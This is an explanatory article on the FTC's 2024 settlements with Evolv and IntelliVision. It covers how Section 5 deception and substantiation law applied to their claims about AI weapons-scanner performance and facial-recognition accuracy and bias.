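# The FTC's 2024 cases against Evolv and IntelliVision over false claims about AI products

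## What were the two cases, and what makes a claim about AI deceptive?

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is the US agency responsible for consumer protection, and it shares responsibility for competition law with the Justice Department. Five commissioners run it. They serve staggered seven-year terms, and no more than three may come from one political party, according to *Politics Aside, Advertising Gains Guidance on Deception and Substantiation in the 1980s*, a history of advertising law by the industry self-regulation group BBB National Programs.

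In late 2024 the FTC settled two cases about companies' claims to customers about what their AI could do. Evolv Technologies, of Massachusetts, makes walk-through security scanners, and about half its business is with schools. The FTC alleged that Evolv had misrepresented how well the scanners detect weapons and ignore harmless belongings. IntelliVision Technologies, of San Jose, California, makes facial recognition software for home security systems and smart home panels. The FTC alleged that IntelliVision lacked support for advertising the software as free of gender and racial bias, and that its claim to one of the highest accuracy rates on the market was false or misleading. Both companies settled without admitting or denying the allegations, so no judge weighed the evidence.

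The FTC brought both cases under Section 5 of the FTC Act, which forbids unfair or deceptive acts or practices in commerce. The Act dates from 1914, and the agency relied on no new AI law. As in a case about a diet pill, the legal question was what the company led its customers to believe and what evidence it had to support that.

### Who brought the cases, and when

Samuel Levine directed the FTC's Bureau of Consumer Protection from 2021 to 2025. He has since become commissioner of New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, according to his official biography there, *DCWP Commissioner*. He oversaw the bureau's work and spoke for it in public, but a bureau director does not decide whether the FTC brings a case. The FTC's *Decision and Order* on IntelliVision shows the usual process, in which the bureau drafted a complaint, gave the company a copy, and proposed to submit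 the draft to the commissioners. The FTC named staff attorneys Michael Atleson and Katherine Campbell as the leads on Evolv, and Robin Rosen Spector and Amanda Koulousias on IntelliVision.

The commissioners approved both cases 5-0. This required only "reason to believe" that a company was breaking the law and a view that proceeding was in the public interest, a much lower bar than proof at trial. Commissioner Holyoak supported the Evolv complaint but objected to a settlement term that let some schools cancel their contracts (Holyoak, 2024, *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*).

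Evolv's chief financial officer signed the settlement on 23 September 2024, according to the signature page of the U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts' *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024). The FTC filed its complaint and the agreed order together in that court on 26 November. On 3 December, it announced the IntelliVision settlement, which went through the agency's own administrative process instead of a court.

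### The test for deception

The FTC Act does not define "deceptive". The working definition comes from a letter that the FTC (1983) sent to Congress in October, over the dissent of two commissioners. Under this definition, a company's claim or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a customer acting reasonably about something that matters to the purchase. The agency later attached the letter to its decision in *In the Matter of Cliffdale Associates, Inc., et al* (1984), a case about a valve that supposedly saved petrol, so lawyers often cite the letter as a 1984 statement.

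The FTC first determines what a claim conveys. If the claim is express, its wording establishes the meaning. If it is implied, the FTC looks at the whole advertisement, including which phrases appear together, and sometimes needs outside evidence of how customers understood the claim. Accurate small print does not necessarily correct a false headline, since a reasonable reader may stop at the headline. The FTC does not have to show that anyone was misled, only that the claim was likely to mislead people.

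Evolv's advertising shows why the overall impression matters. According to Ferguson's summary of the complaint in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024), the company promised screening without "stopping, removing coats or backpacks, or emptying pockets". A school that read this beside a promise to detect weapons would presumably expect one scanner to do both at once, on the same setting. A scanner that could do either one, depending on how the school adjusted it, would not meet that expectation. The settlement order reflects this by covering claims about detecting weapons, claims about ignoring harmless items, and, separately, claims about doing both at once.

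The customer in the test is a reasonable member of the audience the seller addressed. The FTC used an example from a 1963 case to show the limit. A few people may believe that all Danish pastry comes from Denmark, but a baker in America does not deceive anyone by using the name. When a seller addresses a well-informed group, the agency judges the claim in light of what that group knows. This could have mattered here, because neither company sold mainly to households. IntelliVision made its accuracy claim in presentations to trade customers, who might have known how to look up public test results. It is hard to say whether that would have helped the company at trial, and the case settled without deciding the question.

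Sellers also have some room for puffery, meaning boasts so obviously exaggerated that ordinary customers do not take them seriously. But the FTC once rejected a puffery defence from a company that called its television antenna an "electronic miracle", reasoning that the phrase, alongside other inflated claims, made buyers more likely to believe the antenna was superior. IntelliVision's claim of "zero gender or racial bias" is much more specific than "miracle", because it gives a number that customers could reasonably expect someone to have measured.

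The claim must also be material, which means likely to affect what the customer chooses or does. This was probably the easiest part of both cases. The FTC presumes that express claims are material, reasoning that a business would not pay to advertise something it thought customers did not care about. It also presumes that claims about safety, cost and how well a product works are material. Evolv's challenged claims covered all of these, including a promise to cut labour costs by 70% compared with metal detectors. Because the FTC treats materiality and injury as the same thing, it does not have to show separately that a particular school lost money.

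The 1983 letter also helps to explain why products like these attract the FTC's attention. The FTC wrote that it hesitates to bring deception cases over goods that are inexpensive, easy to judge and often bought, because a seller who lies about them loses repeat business. A scanner on a multi-year contract is very different from such goods. Its performance is hard to judge because people presumably rarely bring guns into schools. If the scanner has never sounded an alarm for a weapon, the school cannot easily tell whether there was no weapon or the scanner missed it.

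### Why a company can break the law without a false claim

A claim violates Section 5 if it is false or unsubstantiated. A claim is unsubstantiated if the company lacked adequate evidence when it made the claim, even if it turns out to be true.

It goes back to an FTC decision concerning the drug company Pfizer. As *The Pfizer Reasonable Basis Test*, a law review article, recounts, the agency warned that advertising without a "reasonable basis" would break the law even if the product performed exactly as promised. The FTC (1984) set out the reasoning in a policy statement on advertising substantiation, and the argument is short:

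1. When a company makes an objective claim about a product, it also tells customers, openly or by implication, that it has a reasonable basis for the claim.
2. Customers care about this. They would rely less on the claim if they knew that the company had nothing behind it.
3. So if the company had no reasonable basis, it misled its customers on a material point, whatever the truth about the product.

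An unsubstantiated claim therefore contains a falsehood about the company's evidence. This makes a large difference to how the FTC can prove its case. The FTC might need to run its own tests to prove that a facial recognition system is biased or that a scanner misses knives, but it can prove that the company had no adequate tests by asking for the company's files and having experts judge them.

The FTC used both routes in its IntelliVision charges. Its *Complaint* alleges that the claims about top-ranking accuracy and training on millions of faces were "false or misleading", which commits the agency to saying that the facts were otherwise. It alleges that the claims about bias, and the claim that a photo or video could not fool the software, were false or misleading, *or* that the company had not substantiated them when it made them. The FTC could therefore win on this second group of claims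 even if the software turned out to be better than anyone had shown.

For the same reason, the evidence has to exist before the advertisement runs, and a good test result obtained afterwards does not undo the violation. Under its 1984 statement, the FTC may consider later evidence when deciding whether to bring a case, how good the earlier evidence was, or how broad an order should be. It also conceded that suing over a claim since proved true is often inappropriate. The date of the evidence makes no difference when the FTC charges that a claim is simply false.

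The amount of evidence a company needs depends on the claim. A company that advertises "tests prove" must have the tests. For other claims, the FTC weighs the type of claim and product, the consequences if the claim is false, the benefits if it is true, the cost of gathering evidence, and how much evidence experts in the field would consider reasonable. The FTC gives no formula for combining these factors, so a company cannot calculate in advance exactly how much testing it needs. But the consequences of a false claim about a weapons scanner in a school are severe enough that the standard can hardly be low.

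The courts have accepted this approach. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the First Circuit (2010) decided an appeal by companies that had sold dietary supplements as cures for diseases including cancer. It held that advertising without a reasonable basis was deceptive as a matter of law, as reported in FDA Law Blog's *First Circuit Rules for the FTC in Dietary Supplement Advertising Case*, and it upheld an order for $48 million. The FTC's experts had said the claims needed double-blind, placebo-controlled studies in humans, and the sellers had none. The precedent binds the Massachusetts federal court where the FTC later sued Evolv. But the case concerned supplements, and no court has had to decide what the equivalent of a placebo-controlled study would be for a scanner.

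### Ambiguous claims

Words like "bias" and "accurate" can mean several things, and a company might have evidence for one meaning but not another. Under the FTC's 1983 letter, if a claim conveys more than one meaning to reasonable customers and one of them is false, the seller is liable for the false meaning, even if only a significant minority of reasonable customers would read the claim that way. The 1984 statement extends the rule to evidence. The agency acknowledged that companies seldom have proof for a meaning they did not intend, but it expects them to notice the reasonable readings of their own advertisements and have support for those readings before publishing.

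Commissioner Andrew Ferguson applied this to IntelliVision in a separate opinion, also titled *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024). He declined to say that an unbiased system must have equal error rates for every race and sex. He wrote that other definitions exist, including ones based on what the developers intended or how carefully they trained the system, and that the choice among them is open to philosophical and political dispute. He still voted for the bias charge because IntelliVision had not defined the word and so had to substantiate every reasonable reading of it. One such reading was that the software had equal error rates across these groups, which it did not.

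Ferguson's argument is neat because it lets the FTC police a claim about bias without adopting a theory of bias. It may make a company answer for a definition it never had in mind, but the company chose the word and could have avoided this problem by stating which measure it used and what the result was. The other four commissioners did not sign Ferguson's opinion.

### Levine's warnings and Operation AI Comply

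The FTC had been telling companies that it would apply these rules to AI. In February 2023, Atleson, who later led the Evolv case, wrote on the agency's blog that false or unsubstantiated claims about whether a product works "are our bread and butter", as quoted in MarTech's *FTC warns tech companies about over-hyping AI claims*.

Levine took the same position in an interview with Axios in June 2024. He said claims about AI had to be "truthful and substantiated" and that "the law hasn't changed". He saw no particular need for a separate AI bureau, since companies in every part of the economy were starting to make claims about AI. He did want Congress to restore the FTC's power to obtain refunds, which the Supreme Court had cut back in 2021. The month before, the American Civil Liberties Union had filed a complaint accusing Aon, which sells hiring tools, of deceptively advertising its technology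 as "bias-free". Levine would not discuss Aon in the interview, but he said the agency was ready for such cases, and it later brought one against IntelliVision.

He gave his reasons more fully on 16 September, in a speech to the National Advertising Division, a self-regulatory body of the advertising industry. Levine (2024), in *A Record of Results for American Consumers*, said that the FTC would not create a "regulatory sandbox" for AI, meaning a zone of relaxed rules in which companies could experiment. Earlier FTC leaders had trusted internet companies to look after their users' privacy, and in his view that had failed. He denied that this made the agency hostile to AI: checking claims protects the companies whose products do work from competitors who merely say that theirs do. He pointed to a case that summer over a messaging app's "baseless claim" that AI could keep children safe, and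 told the audience to expect more such actions before the end of the year. (He was speaking for himself, as FTC officials routinely note, but he was well placed to know. Evolv signed its settlement a week later.)

According to Orrick's *FTC Targets Unfair or Deceptive AI Practices With Five New Enforcement Actions* (2024), the FTC announced Operation AI Comply, a set of five cases, on 25 September. The cases were against DoNotPay, which advertised a "robot lawyer" without testing whether it performed at the level of a human lawyer; Rytr, whose writing tool could produce unlimited customer reviews; and three businesses that allegedly promised people large incomes from AI-powered online shops. Lina Khan, then the FTC's chair, said there was "no AI exemption from the laws on the books". Morrison Foerster's *FTC Rolls Out Targeted AI Enforcement* similarly described the operation's name as new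 and the enforcement tools as familiar.

Evolv and IntelliVision were not among the five September cases, although the FTC presented the Evolv case as a continuation of the same work. Four of the September votes were unanimous. The commissioners split 3-2 on Rytr, with Ferguson and Holyoak against, because the FTC went after that company for supplying a tool that other people could use to deceive. All five commissioners agreed when the charge was simply that a company had made claims about its own product that it could not support, and they agreed again on Evolv and IntelliVision.

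Levine's comments on the two settlements were similar to what he had been saying all year. On Evolv, he stressed that support for a claim is especially important when children's safety is involved, and warned that companies without that support "can expect to hear from the FTC". On IntelliVision, he said companies should not advertise bias-free AI "unless they can back those claims up".

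## What did Evolv claim about its weapons scanners, and what did the evidence show?

Evolv Express is a walk-through gateway with two lanes. People walk through at a normal pace, carrying their bags, and guards stop only those who set off an alert. A safety document from Evolv (2024) explains that the gateway emits extremely low frequency radio waves, which magnetise metal objects or induce electric currents in them. Software uses the response to calculate each object's magnetic polarisability tensor, a small table of numbers describing how the object reacts to a magnetic field from each direction. These numbers depend on the object's volume, shape, conductivity and permeability (how easily it magnetises). Classification software then separates threats from everything else. Evolv trained it on databases of firearms, metal bombs and other threats, and of ordinary belongings such as keys, belts,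 phones and laptops.

Express measures the metal someone is carrying, without producing a picture of it, and its software estimates how closely that metal resembles a weapon. A knife contains much less metal than most handguns, and a student's bag may hold a laptop, a steel bottle and several ring binders, so the measurements for weapons and harmless items overlap. The sensitivity setting, which the customer can adjust, determines how close the resemblance must be before the alarm sounds. Because of the overlap, a higher setting misses fewer weapons but stops more people who have none. Only better sensors or a better classifier could reduce both missed weapons and false alarms at once.

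Evolv publishes figures that show how steep the trade-off is. In a sales document for eXpedite, its separate scanner for bags, Evolv lists the alert rate, which is the share of people who set off Express, at four sensitivity levels:

| Sensitivity level | Express alone | Express, with bags going through eXpedite |
|---|---|---|
| D | 5% | 1% |
| E | 27% | 2% |
| F | 43% | 6% |
| G | 60% | 16% |

The alert rate includes alerts for both armed and unarmed people, but so few people carry weapons that it should be close to the false alarm rate. The figures are rough because Evolv attaches a footnote to most of them and the result at any entrance depends on what people bring. At these rates, a school with 1,000 students would have about 50 alerts each morning at level D and 600 at level G. If a guard needs 30 seconds to resolve each alert, that is 25 minutes of work at D and five hours at G. The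 right-hand column suggests that items in bags cause most of the alerts.

False alarms can also make detection worse. Evolv (2026) warns in its own sales material that frequent alarms may tire operators and lead to missed threats.

### What Evolv promised

In its first count, the FTC alleged that Evolv had made false and unsubstantiated claims that Express would detect all weapons, ignore harmless items in pockets and bags, and beat metal detectors on accuracy, speed, false alarms and labour costs. Evolv claimed that Express was ten times faster than metal detectors, according to DataGuidance's case summary, *USA* (2024).

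Evolv boasted of "weapons-free zones", and its chief executive, Peter George, said its systems "have the signatures for all the weapons that are out there", according to BBC News' *AI scanner used in hundreds of US schools misses knives*. The company softened its wording before the FTC sued. Truth in Advertising, a group that monitors marketing, found that Evolv changed "weapons-free zones" in September 2022 to "safe zones" by that November and "safer zones" a year later, and changed "10X faster" to "up to 10X faster". Evolv said on its website that it regretted any confusion and that no technology was "100% foolproof". The correction was sensible, but it came too late for schools that had relied on the earlier wording when they signed multi-year contracts.

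Evolv also advertised Express as "AI-powered", which the FTC called "a very deliberate choice", according to the lawyer Yaron Dori's summary of the complaint. Evolv had insisted that Express was a "weapons detection" system and not a metal detector. The FTC called this "solely a marketing distinction", because Express detects only metal and harmless metal can set it off.

The FTC alleged that Evolv's system did not perform as advertised, and its case did not depend on showing that the system had no AI. A classifier trained on examples is AI in the ordinary sense of the term, and a good one could make a metal detector much more useful. *Why We Believe Evolv Express Is Not Actually Intelligent*, published by IPVM, which covers security equipment, disputed the AI label. Evolv replied that it would keep using AI to improve performance but declined to elaborate on its "AI-trained algorithm", so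 outsiders can't easily tell how much the software contributes.

According to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, a typical Evolv contract costs tens of thousands of dollars a year, five times the cost of traditional metal detectors.

DataGuidance notes that the FTC's allegations also covered Evolv's statements about testing by US and UK agencies. In February 2024, Evolv announced that testers including the UK's National Protective Security Authority had found Express "highly effective" at detecting firearms and many other weapons. According to Silicon UK's *AI Security Company Backtracks On UK Testing Claims*, the BBC found that the authority does not do this kind of testing, and Evolv changed the text after speaking to the authority.

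### What happened in schools

The FTC alleged that in October 2022, Express failed to detect a seven-inch knife that a student brought into a high school in Utica, New York, and used to stab another student. Louisville Public Media (2023) reported that the victim later sued Evolv, accusing it of misrepresenting its technology.

After the stabbing, school officials raised the sensitivity and the false alarm rate doubled to 50%, according to Gizmodo's account of the complaint in *Feds Say Evolv Is Over-Hyping AI Tech in Gun Detectors*. The FTC's announcement does not define the rate, but the 50% figure presumably means that about half of the students without weapons set off an alarm. Evolv's published figures fit that reading, since moving from level E to between F and G would have roughly the same effect.

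The superintendent told the school board in November that Express was "not a reliable system for detecting knives", WCNC reported. He said Evolv had designed the system to prevent mass casualties at arenas and stadiums, and that it was not practical for schools. The district removed its scanners.

Evolv had allegedly promised to detect all weapons, and a single missed knife is enough to contradict that, although one stabbing cannot establish a detection rate. To improve its chance of catching the next knife, the school then had to accept searching about half of its students. This may be more telling than the stabbing, because it bears on the promise to find weapons while ignoring belongings.

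The FTC also alleged that Express missed an off-duty police officer's gun and sounded an alarm for a student's lunchbox. Other schools reported false alarms too. The school district in Rockford, Illinois, spent more than $2.5 million on scanners for five high schools. Express found five knives there but repeatedly flagged laptops, according to NBC Chicago's *FTC finds Evolv 'made false claims,' 'misrepresented' weapons detectors' capabilities*. In emails obtained by Vice, a school staff member complained that "weapons of mass instruction" set off the scanner for almost every child. Ten people could barely manage one entrance, and the suggested remedy was to ask students to bring fewer binders. NBC Chicago also reported stabbings at schools with Evolv scanners in Columbus, Ohio, and Buffalo, New York. These stabbings are weaker evidence than the Utica case, since a knife can get into a school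 without passing through the front entrance.

In 2023 Evolv introduced a more sensitive setting to catch more knives. It told customers that Express would still miss some, that false alarms would increase and that they might need more staff. It also advised schools to add conveyor belts and other ways of diverting harmless items by hand. The FTC argued that this made Express more like the cheaper metal detectors it was supposed to improve on. The argument is persuasive, because Evolv had advertised screening that didn't require people to take anything out of their bags.

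The Granite School District in Utah paid $280,000 for a four-year lease on its scanners and $250,000 a year for security staff, according to KSL's *FTC settles with weapons detector company used in Utah schools*, and students had to put their Chromebook laptops on a conveyor. Staffing therefore cost more than three times as much per year as the scanners. This does not by itself disprove the claimed 70% saving, because the district might have needed even more guards if it had used metal detectors. But a saving that large would have mattered a great deal to a school's budget, so Evolv needed good evidence for it.

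Granite officials still considered the scanners an "effective deterrent" and reported a strong correlation between their arrival and a fall in weapons on campus. Deterrence is plausible, since a student who expects a scanner to work may leave a knife at home even if the scanner would have missed it. But a correlation in one district is weak evidence, and a scanner that deters people could still miss many weapons.

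### The New York subway trial

New York City tested Evolv's Express scanners at 20 subway stations from July to October 2024. According to EFF, the 2,749 scans produced 118 false alarms and found 12 knives and no guns.

If 12 of the people scanned had a knife, the other 2,737 did not, and the 118 false alarms among them give a false alarm rate of about 4.3%. Assuming one alarm for each knife, 12 of the 130 alarms were correct, or about 9%.

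Both figures describe the same trial, but they differ widely because knives were rare. The city found one for about every 229 scans, so even a small error rate among everyone else produced many more false alarms than real ones. EFF considers these false alarms dangerous as well as inconvenient, because an officer who expects an armed person may hurt someone who is unarmed.

Neither calculation gives the detection rate, because the counts leave out weapons that passed through without an alarm. Express caught every weapon if the 12 knives were the only ones, but only half if it missed another 12. Evolv's claim, quoted by Truth in Advertising, to have "detected and stopped" more than 355,000 weapons since 2022 also leaves out the number missed, so it is little evidence of how good the scanner is.

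The subway's false alarm rate was also far below Utica's 50%. Subway passengers presumably carry fewer binders, and the settings may have been different. About 4.7% of the scans produced an alarm of either kind, close to the 5% that Evolv lists for level D. A low false alarm rate therefore means little without a detection rate measured at the same setting. The Legal Aid Society, which provides lawyers to poor New Yorkers, called the trial "objectively a failure", StateScoop reported.

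### The "fully independent" test

To measure a detection rate, testers must carry known weapons through the scanner. The National Center for Spectator Sports Safety and Security (NCS4), part of the University of Southern Mississippi, did this at a stadium in Columbus, Ohio, in October 2021. Evolv presented the resulting report as "third party validation" from a "fully independent third party". The FTC's second count alleged that this description was deceptive because Evolv had not disclosed its own part in the work.

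NCS4 published a 25-page report in March 2022 that gave Express 2.84 out of 3. A 52-page version stayed private until the university released it, apparently by mistake, in response to a public records request from IPVM. In that version, Express detected many types of guns every time, as BBC News' *Manchester Arena's weapon scanning tech questioned* reported. But it missed micro-compact handguns on two passes, for a detection rate of 92%, and scored only 1.3 out of 3 on large knives.

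Reported detection rates for knives vary by source. BBC News reported that Express missed 42% of large knives in 24 walk-throughs, which works out to 14 detections and 10 misses and matches the 58% detection rate given by NBC Chicago. IPVM puts the rate for all knives at 53%, with some knives never detected. Because the sample was small, the 95% confidence interval for the large-knife detection rate is wide, running from roughly 39% to 76% if the 24 walk-throughs are treated as independent trials. Even 76% is far short of detecting all weapons, and IPVM reports that the testers were using one of the scanner's highest sensitivity settings.

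The scanner could score 2.84 despite these results because NCS4 averaged eight tests of metal detection into one public score of 2.7, which hid the 1.3 for knives. It then averaged that score with others for unrelated features. For example, the scanner earned full marks for having visible settings and for showing a red icon when a tablet lost its connection. The testers also did not try laptops, umbrellas or other large harmless objects, so even if the scanner had detected every knife, the exercise could not have shown that Express finds weapons without flagging the harmless items students carry.

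IPVM's *NCS4's Secretly Paid-For, Manipulated Research Results* describes more than 1,000 pages of documents, according to which Evolv had a considerable role in this design. NCS4 sent the company a template for the scoring criteria in July 2021, and Evolv wrote successive drafts until the day before the test. An NCS4 director encouraged Evolv to add more capabilities, calling the exercise "a great time to showcase" what it showed in its demonstrations. A draft agreement named Evolv as the sponsor, and two people familiar with the costs put the price at about $20,000. Evolv also sponsored at least two conference luncheons, listed at $10,000 each.

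The report then went through at least 14 drafts. IPVM found that an Evolv vice-president had changed "will" to "may" in a statement about umbrellas and similar items causing false alerts. The published version also omitted the evaluators' recommendation of "full-transparency to potential customers". According to Commissioner Ferguson's summary, the FTC alleged that Evolv helped to design the experiment, worked with NCS4 to remove negative information, and sponsored luncheons at NCS4 conferences, all without telling customers.

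Evolv and NCS4 disputed much of this. Evolv said it had never asked for changes to the scores, but IPVM reported that, the day before publication, Evolv's marketing chief had asked NCS4 to delete one, which NCS4 left in. NCS4 said Evolv's tracked changes were only feedback and that the evaluators approved any changes to their comments. Evolv also argued that publishing the weaknesses would show attackers how to get around the scanners, and said customers could read the private version if they signed a confidentiality agreement.

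Security is a reason to withhold details, since a list of the knives that Express misses would help someone planning an attack, but it does not justify calling the test fully independent. Customers could also have learned that knife detection was unreliable without learning which knives the scanner missed. The offer of a private copy did not reach every customer. WCNC reported that Columbus City Schools confirmed it had not received the NCS4 report before buying its scanners.

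NCS4's defence of its own work was probably worse for Evolv than the leaked scores. Evolv had advertised the report as validation, but NCS4's director told IPVM that such reports are "not research output or a validation of capabilities", because the exercises lack the necessary controls.

### Was the case only about old marketing?

Evolv said it disagreed with the allegations. According to its statement, the FTC "did not challenge the core efficacy of Evolv's products" and was concerned with how "historical marketing materials" had described them. Mike Ellenbogen, the interim chief executive, said the inquiry was about "past marketing language" rather than the system's ability to add value to security operations.

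This is partly right. The FTC did not need to prove that Express was useless, and it did not ask the court to remove the scanners from schools. A scanner can detect most guns and be worth having at a stadium even if its advertising overstates what it can do.

But to show that Evolv's performance claims were false, the FTC had to address how well the scanners performed. By Ferguson's account, it alleged that Express failed to reliably detect guns and knives at average sensitivity settings, and that false alarms reached 50% at settings that detected weapons better. For a school deciding whether to buy the system, those allegations call its effectiveness into question. Evolv's statement is accurate only if "core efficacy" means something much weaker, such as being able to detect some weapons.

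The word "historical" is also generous to Evolv. The FTC alleged in its complaint that Evolv was still holding customers to contracts it had won through the misleading claims, and Evolv made its mistaken statement about British government testing in February 2024, four months after disclosing the FTC's investigation. Evolv's current product page, *Creating Safer Experiences for Millions Worldwide*, still cites the NCS4 exercise in a footnote as one of the company's third-party tests, next to a warning that no security system will stop every threat.

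## What did IntelliVision claim about accuracy and bias, and how was it checked?

IntelliVision sold its facial recognition software to equipment makers, large end users and large integrators, which build other companies' components into complete systems. Its parent company, Nice North America, sold two home products that contained the software, the 2GIG Edge security system and the Elan Intelligent Touch Panel, which controls smart home features. Residents register their faces on the device and later scan them to gain access.

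Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) tested face recognition software for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency. Their report, *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, explains how such software works. A detector first finds the face in a picture. A neural network then converts the face into a list of numbers, and the software compares this list with a stored one to produce a similarity score. If the score reaches a set threshold, the software treats the two faces as belonging to the same person.

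The software can make a false match, where it treats two different people as the same person, or a false non-match, where it treats two images of one person as different people. On a home panel, a false non-match usually means a resident has to try again, while a false match could let a stranger in. Raising the threshold reduces false matches but causes more false non-matches, so an "accuracy" figure means little unless the seller says which error it counts and at what threshold.

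### The three counts

IntelliVision advertised its software as free of racial and gender bias on its website from late 2018 to early 2024, according to the complaint, the FTC's *In the Matter of IntelliVision Technologies Corp*. The accuracy claim appeared in presentations to trade customers. The FTC grouped the claims into three counts:

| Count | Claim | What the FTC alleged | Charge |
|---|---|---|---|
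| I | One of the highest accuracy rates on the market | Not among NIST's top 100 on false non-matches | False or misleading |
| I | Trained on millions of faces | Trained on images of about 100,000 people | False or misleading |
| II | Zero gender or racial bias | Error rates differed by sex and region of birth, and the company had no tests to support the claim | False or misleading, or unsubstantiated |
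| III | A photo or video cannot fool the anti-spoofing check | The company's tests were not sufficient for such an absolute claim | False or misleading, or unsubstantiated |

Count II also covered IntelliVision's claims that its software could detect faces of all ethnicities without racial bias and that the company had used "multi-ethnic and gender datasets" to ensure there was no built-in bias.

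### Was the software among the most accurate?

Developers submit algorithms to NIST, which runs them on large government collections of photographs. In the one-to-one tests, an algorithm decides whether two photos show the same person. NIST sets each algorithm's threshold to give them all the same false match rate, for example one in 100,000, and then compares their false non-match rates. This prevents a developer from getting a better false non-match rate by accepting more false matches.

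IntelliVision submitted algorithms to NIST in 2019, 2022 and 2023. The FTC alleged that none of them was among the 100 best on false non-matches as of 19 December 2023, but it gave neither their exact ranks nor their error rates. Neurotechnology, a company that competes in the tests, says on its page *FRTE 1:1 Verification* that NIST's table listed 396 algorithms in March 2023. In a table of about that size, an algorithm outside the top 100 could still rank above most of the others.

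The gap in accuracy might also have been small. In October 2026, the best developer that Neurotechnology lists missed 0.20% of pairs of police mugshots showing the same person, and the median developer missed 0.44%, a difference of about two or three pairs in every thousand. If the field was similarly close in late 2023, a mid-ranked algorithm would have been almost as useful on a home panel as the best one.

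Earlier results are much worse for IntelliVision. *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 1* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2020) covered 207 algorithms, including one that IntelliVision had submitted in August 2019. IntelliVision's algorithm missed 6.10% of genuine mugshot pairs at a false match rate of one in 100,000, and ranked 165th. The leader missed 0.27%, and the median algorithm missed about 1.4%. When NIST compared visa portraits with webcam photos from border crossings, at a stricter false match rate of one in a million, IntelliVision missed 8.05% and the leader 0.42%. IntelliVision's error rate was roughly 20 times the leader's on both tests. Its previous version, from October 2017, had missed 10.90% of the mugshot pairs, so the software was improving.

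Low memory use doesn't explain most of the accuracy gap between IntelliVision's algorithm and better ones. IntelliVision might have had a better argument if "the market" meant software small enough to run on a cheap device, since its 2019 algorithm needed only 81 megabytes of memory at its peak. That was the ninth-lowest figure in the 2020 report, and some competitors needed more than a thousand. But an algorithm from Rank One Computing needed only 70 megabytes and missed just 0.82% of the mugshot pairs.

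The company did somewhat better in NIST's one-to-many tests, in which an algorithm searches a whole database for a person. Biometric Update's *IntelliVision censured for misleading biometric accuracy and bias claims by FTC* reported that an algorithm submitted in 2022 ranked 74th on border photos taken at least ten years apart and 95th in a category that used visa photos and images from self-service kiosks. Biometric Update's *Facial recognition algorithms hit new accuracy highs in latest NIST test* reported that NIST had evaluated more than 300 one-to-many algorithms from over 100 developers by February 2023. Ranking 95th would put an algorithm in the top third of 300, but close to the bottom if only the best entry from each of 100 developers were counted. Either way, it is hard to call this one of the highest accuracy rates on the market.

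IntelliVision once had a result that would have supported such a boast. Biometric Update's *IntelliVision achieves 93% accuracy in Megaface face recognition challenge* describes the company's March 2018 announcement that it had scored over 93% on MegaFace, a million-face-scale recognition benchmark. The company said this placed it second in the world and first among commercial products. The FTC did not mention MegaFace in its complaint and alleged that the company had no testing to support the accuracy claim. A good result on a different test in 2018 would in any case have been weak support for a claim made years later, because competitors kept submitting better algorithms.

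### Millions of faces, or 100,000 people?

The FTC alleged that IntelliVision had trained its software on images of about 100,000 people and used technology to create multiple variants of those images. Developers commonly do this, and the practice is not deceptive in itself. A variant might show the same face in dimmer light or from another angle, which helps the software recognise that person under new conditions.

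But altering pictures doesn't show the software anyone new. To avoid false matches, the software has to learn which features distinguish one person from another, and 20 versions of one face teach it little about how that face differs from other people's. If the original collection contains few East African women, altering their pictures doesn't increase the number of East African women the software can learn from.

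The wording of the claim made a difference here. IntelliVision's website mentioned "millions of faces" in one place and "millions of images" in another. With 20 variants per person, 100,000 people would yield two million images, so the second phrase could have been literally true. The FTC charged only the claim about faces. (The settlement order requires the company's records of future tests to give the number of images and the number of people separately, according to the FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order to Aid Public Comment*.)

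The size of the training set also mattered because IntelliVision used it to support its claim about bias. On its website, the company promised "zero gender or racial bias through model training with millions of faces", which gave customers who believed the number a reason to believe the bias claim too.

### What NIST found about sex and race

For their 2019 study, Grother and colleagues ran 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people. They used mugshots, along with photos of applicants for immigration benefits, visa applicants and travellers at the border. Race was recorded only for the mugshots, so for the other photos the researchers used country of birth, which they considered a reasonable proxy for race in the 24 countries they selected.

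False match rates often varied between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100. On the application photos, they were highest for people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and lowest for Eastern Europeans. On the mugshots, they were highest for American Indians. Women had more false matches than men, although sex made less difference than race. False non-match rates varied much less, often by a factor of less than three.

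The two errors have different causes. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* explains that false non-matches depend heavily on the quality of the photo. A camera may underexpose dark skin or point at a bad angle for someone very tall. False match rates can differ between groups even with excellent photos, when an algorithm gives systematically higher similarity scores to pairs of people from one group. This can happen when the training data includes too few people from that group.

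Most systems apply one threshold to everyone, so a group whose scores are generally higher will have more false matches. Grother and colleagues criticise academic studies that adjust the threshold until each group has the same false match rate and then compare only false non-matches, which hides the larger difference between groups, the one in false matches.

A very accurate system can still treat groups differently. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that software wrongly accepts one in 100,000 strangers from group A and one in 10,000 from group B. If a million strangers from each group tried to get in, it would admit 10 from group A and 100 from group B, a tenfold difference in false matches. The seller could still truthfully advertise accuracy above 99.9% for both groups, because the software correctly rejects 99.999% of strangers from group A and 99.99% from group B.

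*What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics*, from the Security Industry Association, a trade group, cites one NIST example with a false match rate of 0.1% for Black women, ten times the rate for white men. The association stresses that 0.1% is still low. That is a fair point about whether to use the technology, and the practical difference may be slight on a home panel, where strangers rarely try their faces. But even a small difference would contradict a company's advertised claim of zero bias.

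The FTC alleged that NIST's public results showed error rates for IntelliVision's algorithms that differed by region of birth, sex and other characteristics, but it did not say by how much. NIST found such differences in most algorithms, so the allegation shows that IntelliVision advertised something very few competitors could have supported either, but not that its software was worse than theirs in this respect.

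A later NIST report divided each algorithm's highest false match rate for any group by the geometric mean across groups, so a score of 1 would mean parity. Scores ranged from slightly over 6 to more than 300, according to Biometric Update's *NIST seeks feedback on measurement of biometric bias*. NIST's groups can also differ by age, so race and sex may not account for all of the disparity. In the 2019 study, some highly accurate one-to-many algorithms had no detectable differences in false matches, so parity was possible on at least one kind of test. IntelliVision would have needed a similar result to support its claim about bias, and the FTC alleged that it had none.

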